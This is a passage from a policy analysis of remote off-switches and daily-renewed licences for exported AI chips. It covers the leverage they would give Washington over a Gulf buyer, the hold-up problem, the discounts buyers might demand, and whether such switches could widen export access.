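| Stops renewing daily licences on chips that fall back to 1% of normal speed | The equivalent of 350 | The equivalent of 280 | The equivalent of 210 |

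Location reports leave the company with as many chips as a sales ban does, but they show Washington which buyers to refuse. If the reports showed that another Gulf company had lost track of its chips, BIS could punish only that company.

The gap between a sales ban and a switch is widest at the start of a dispute. Over 18 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were unavailable, a sales ban would reduce the company's computing by about 0.5%, while a switch with daily licences would reduce it by about 97%. The ban would therefore give almost no leverage to a government that wanted to win a dispute quickly.

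Over two years the ban is more serious than the table shows, because other countries would keep buying. If their stocks doubled every year, the company's share of the world's computing would fall to about 40% of its original level after one year and 15% after two. That would ruin a plan to become a leader in AI. A country that mainly wants to keep its tax office working could tolerate the ban for much longer.

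A 1% fallback would also leave the company worse off than if it had 350 full-speed chips. If every operation slowed equally, its 35,000 chips would have the same total capacity as those 350, but an answer that normally took two seconds would take more than three minutes. The company could still run jobs overnight, but its customers would probably leave.

The longer the chip licences last, the less leverage a switch adds. If one-year licences came up for renewal evenly over the year, about 96 chips would stop each day, and roughly three-quarters of the company's chips would still be running after 90 days. If each licence lasted five years, as long as the chip itself, 7,000 would expire every year. The company retires that many chips a year anyway, so the switch would add nothing to a sales ban.

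A switch would also add little leverage if the company rented its 35,000 chips from an American cloud provider, because Washington can already order the provider to cut the company off.

### The hold-up problem

Buyers have the most bargaining power before they pay. Afterwards, they can face what economists call the "hold-up problem". Once one side has made an investment that is worth much less without the other side's cooperation, the other side can demand better terms. A standard example is a power station built next to a coal mine. Once the station is built, the mine's owner can raise the price of coal to just below the cost of bringing it in from elsewhere.

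Chips that need licences would put their buyers in the same position as the power station's owner. Suppose the Gulf company pays $1.75 billion for its chips, at an assumed $50,000 each, and $1.25 billion for the building and its power supply. It expects the computing to be worth $4 billion, which would leave a profit of $1 billion. If the chips stopped for good, it could recover perhaps $1 billion by selling the building. Once it had spent its money, it would therefore be better off meeting any demand that cost it less than $3 billion rather than losing the chips. Washington could ask the company to pay money, make a large investment in the United States, or drop a Chinese supplier.

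A buyer who anticipated this would pay less. If the company thought there was a one-in-five chance of a demand that would cost it $2 billion, the switch would reduce its expected profit by $400 million, or about $11,400 a chip, so it would want a 23% discount. If it put the chance at one in two, its expected profit would fall to zero and it would gain nothing by buying.

This fear could reduce sales even if nobody in Washington planned to exploit the switch. The government would gain the leverage, but Nvidia would have to offer the discount or lose the order. Huang told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and a switch that drove buyers away would work against that goal.

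Hold-up is also possible without a switch, because a company that has built halls and power lines for 500,000 chips and received 35,000 badly needs the rest. Washington reportedly delayed the Gulf shipments until the UAE kept its investment promises, which looks like a mild case of hold-up. But ordinary chips are beyond Washington's reach once delivered, so each delivery strengthens the buyer's position, whereas a switch would let Washington threaten to shut off more computing with each delivery.

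Nobody yet sells AI chips that need licences, so it is hard to say how much less buyers would spend. CSIS warns that even the milder controls in the Chip Security Act could push customers towards suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, and compares this to allies' second thoughts about the F-35. The comparison is only partly convincing, because two other allies, Belgium and Denmark, decided to buy more of the jets after the dispute began. Also, no company from the four countries CSIS names yet sells nearly as many advanced AI chips as Nvidia. For the next few years, buyers would be more likely to place smaller orders, demand lower prices and invest in alternatives than to give up American chips altogether.

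### Whether a switch could widen access

Supporters of off-switches can answer the argument about lost sales by arguing that Washington might allow more sales if it could disable chips that ended up in the wrong hands. O'Gara and colleagues made this case about sales to countries that the United States suspects of letting chips through to China, and it is the best reason for a buyer to consider a switch.

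A simple calculation suggests that the most trusted buyers have the least to gain from a switch. Suppose officials value a sale at one unit and expect 20 units of harm if the chips reach a Chinese military laboratory. They should approve the sale only if the risk of that is below 5%. If a switch would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, they could accept a risk of up to 50%. A buyer with a 20% risk would then get chips it could not otherwise have had, and might reasonably put up with the possibility of hold-up. A buyer with a 1% risk would have got the chips anyway, so the switch would bring it new dangers and no extra supply.

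No buyer is known to have accepted a remote off switch in exchange for more chips. The US approved chip exports to the Gulf on conditions about security and reporting. When it later gave the UAE access to chips without export licences, it published no requirement for a switch.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS handles applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse them, but it now considers each case individually. The conditions include a volume cap and customer checks, but no known off-switch. Washington can hardly argue that it needs an off-switch to sell H200s to India when it will consider selling them to its main rival without one. Officials might well want stronger controls on better chips, though, since the H200 was no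 longer Nvidia's best.

The November 2026 rule's exemption for American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries does not involve a switch either. Exporters must report these sales, but Washington otherwise relied on American ownership to make them safe, much as it did when it asked G42 to become an American company.

Foreign buyers haven't yet gotten better terms from location reporting either. Two weeks after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the tool is free and that Nvidia would also apply the government's new remote-access rules to its servers worldwide. BIS has not announced any easing of its rules in return. The requirement is only a few days old, though, and the Chip Security Act could still lead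 Commerce to recommend easing the rules.

These cases don't prove the supporters wrong, because Washington could not have asked for a reliable switch when no company had one to offer. If one had existed, G42 might not have waited so long for its first chips, and BIS might not have imposed its new licence requirement on Malaysia. But the deals show that Washington has been willing to expand access in return for oversight, American ownership and investment. A friendly buyer that can offer those has little reason to volunteer for a switch.

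A buyer that Washington trusts less might still want to accept a switch in exchange for additional export licences. It would need to get those licences before installing the first chip with a switch. If it accepted the switch in return for a promise of later shipments, Washington could ask for something else before sending them, and could also threaten to disable the chips that had already arrived.
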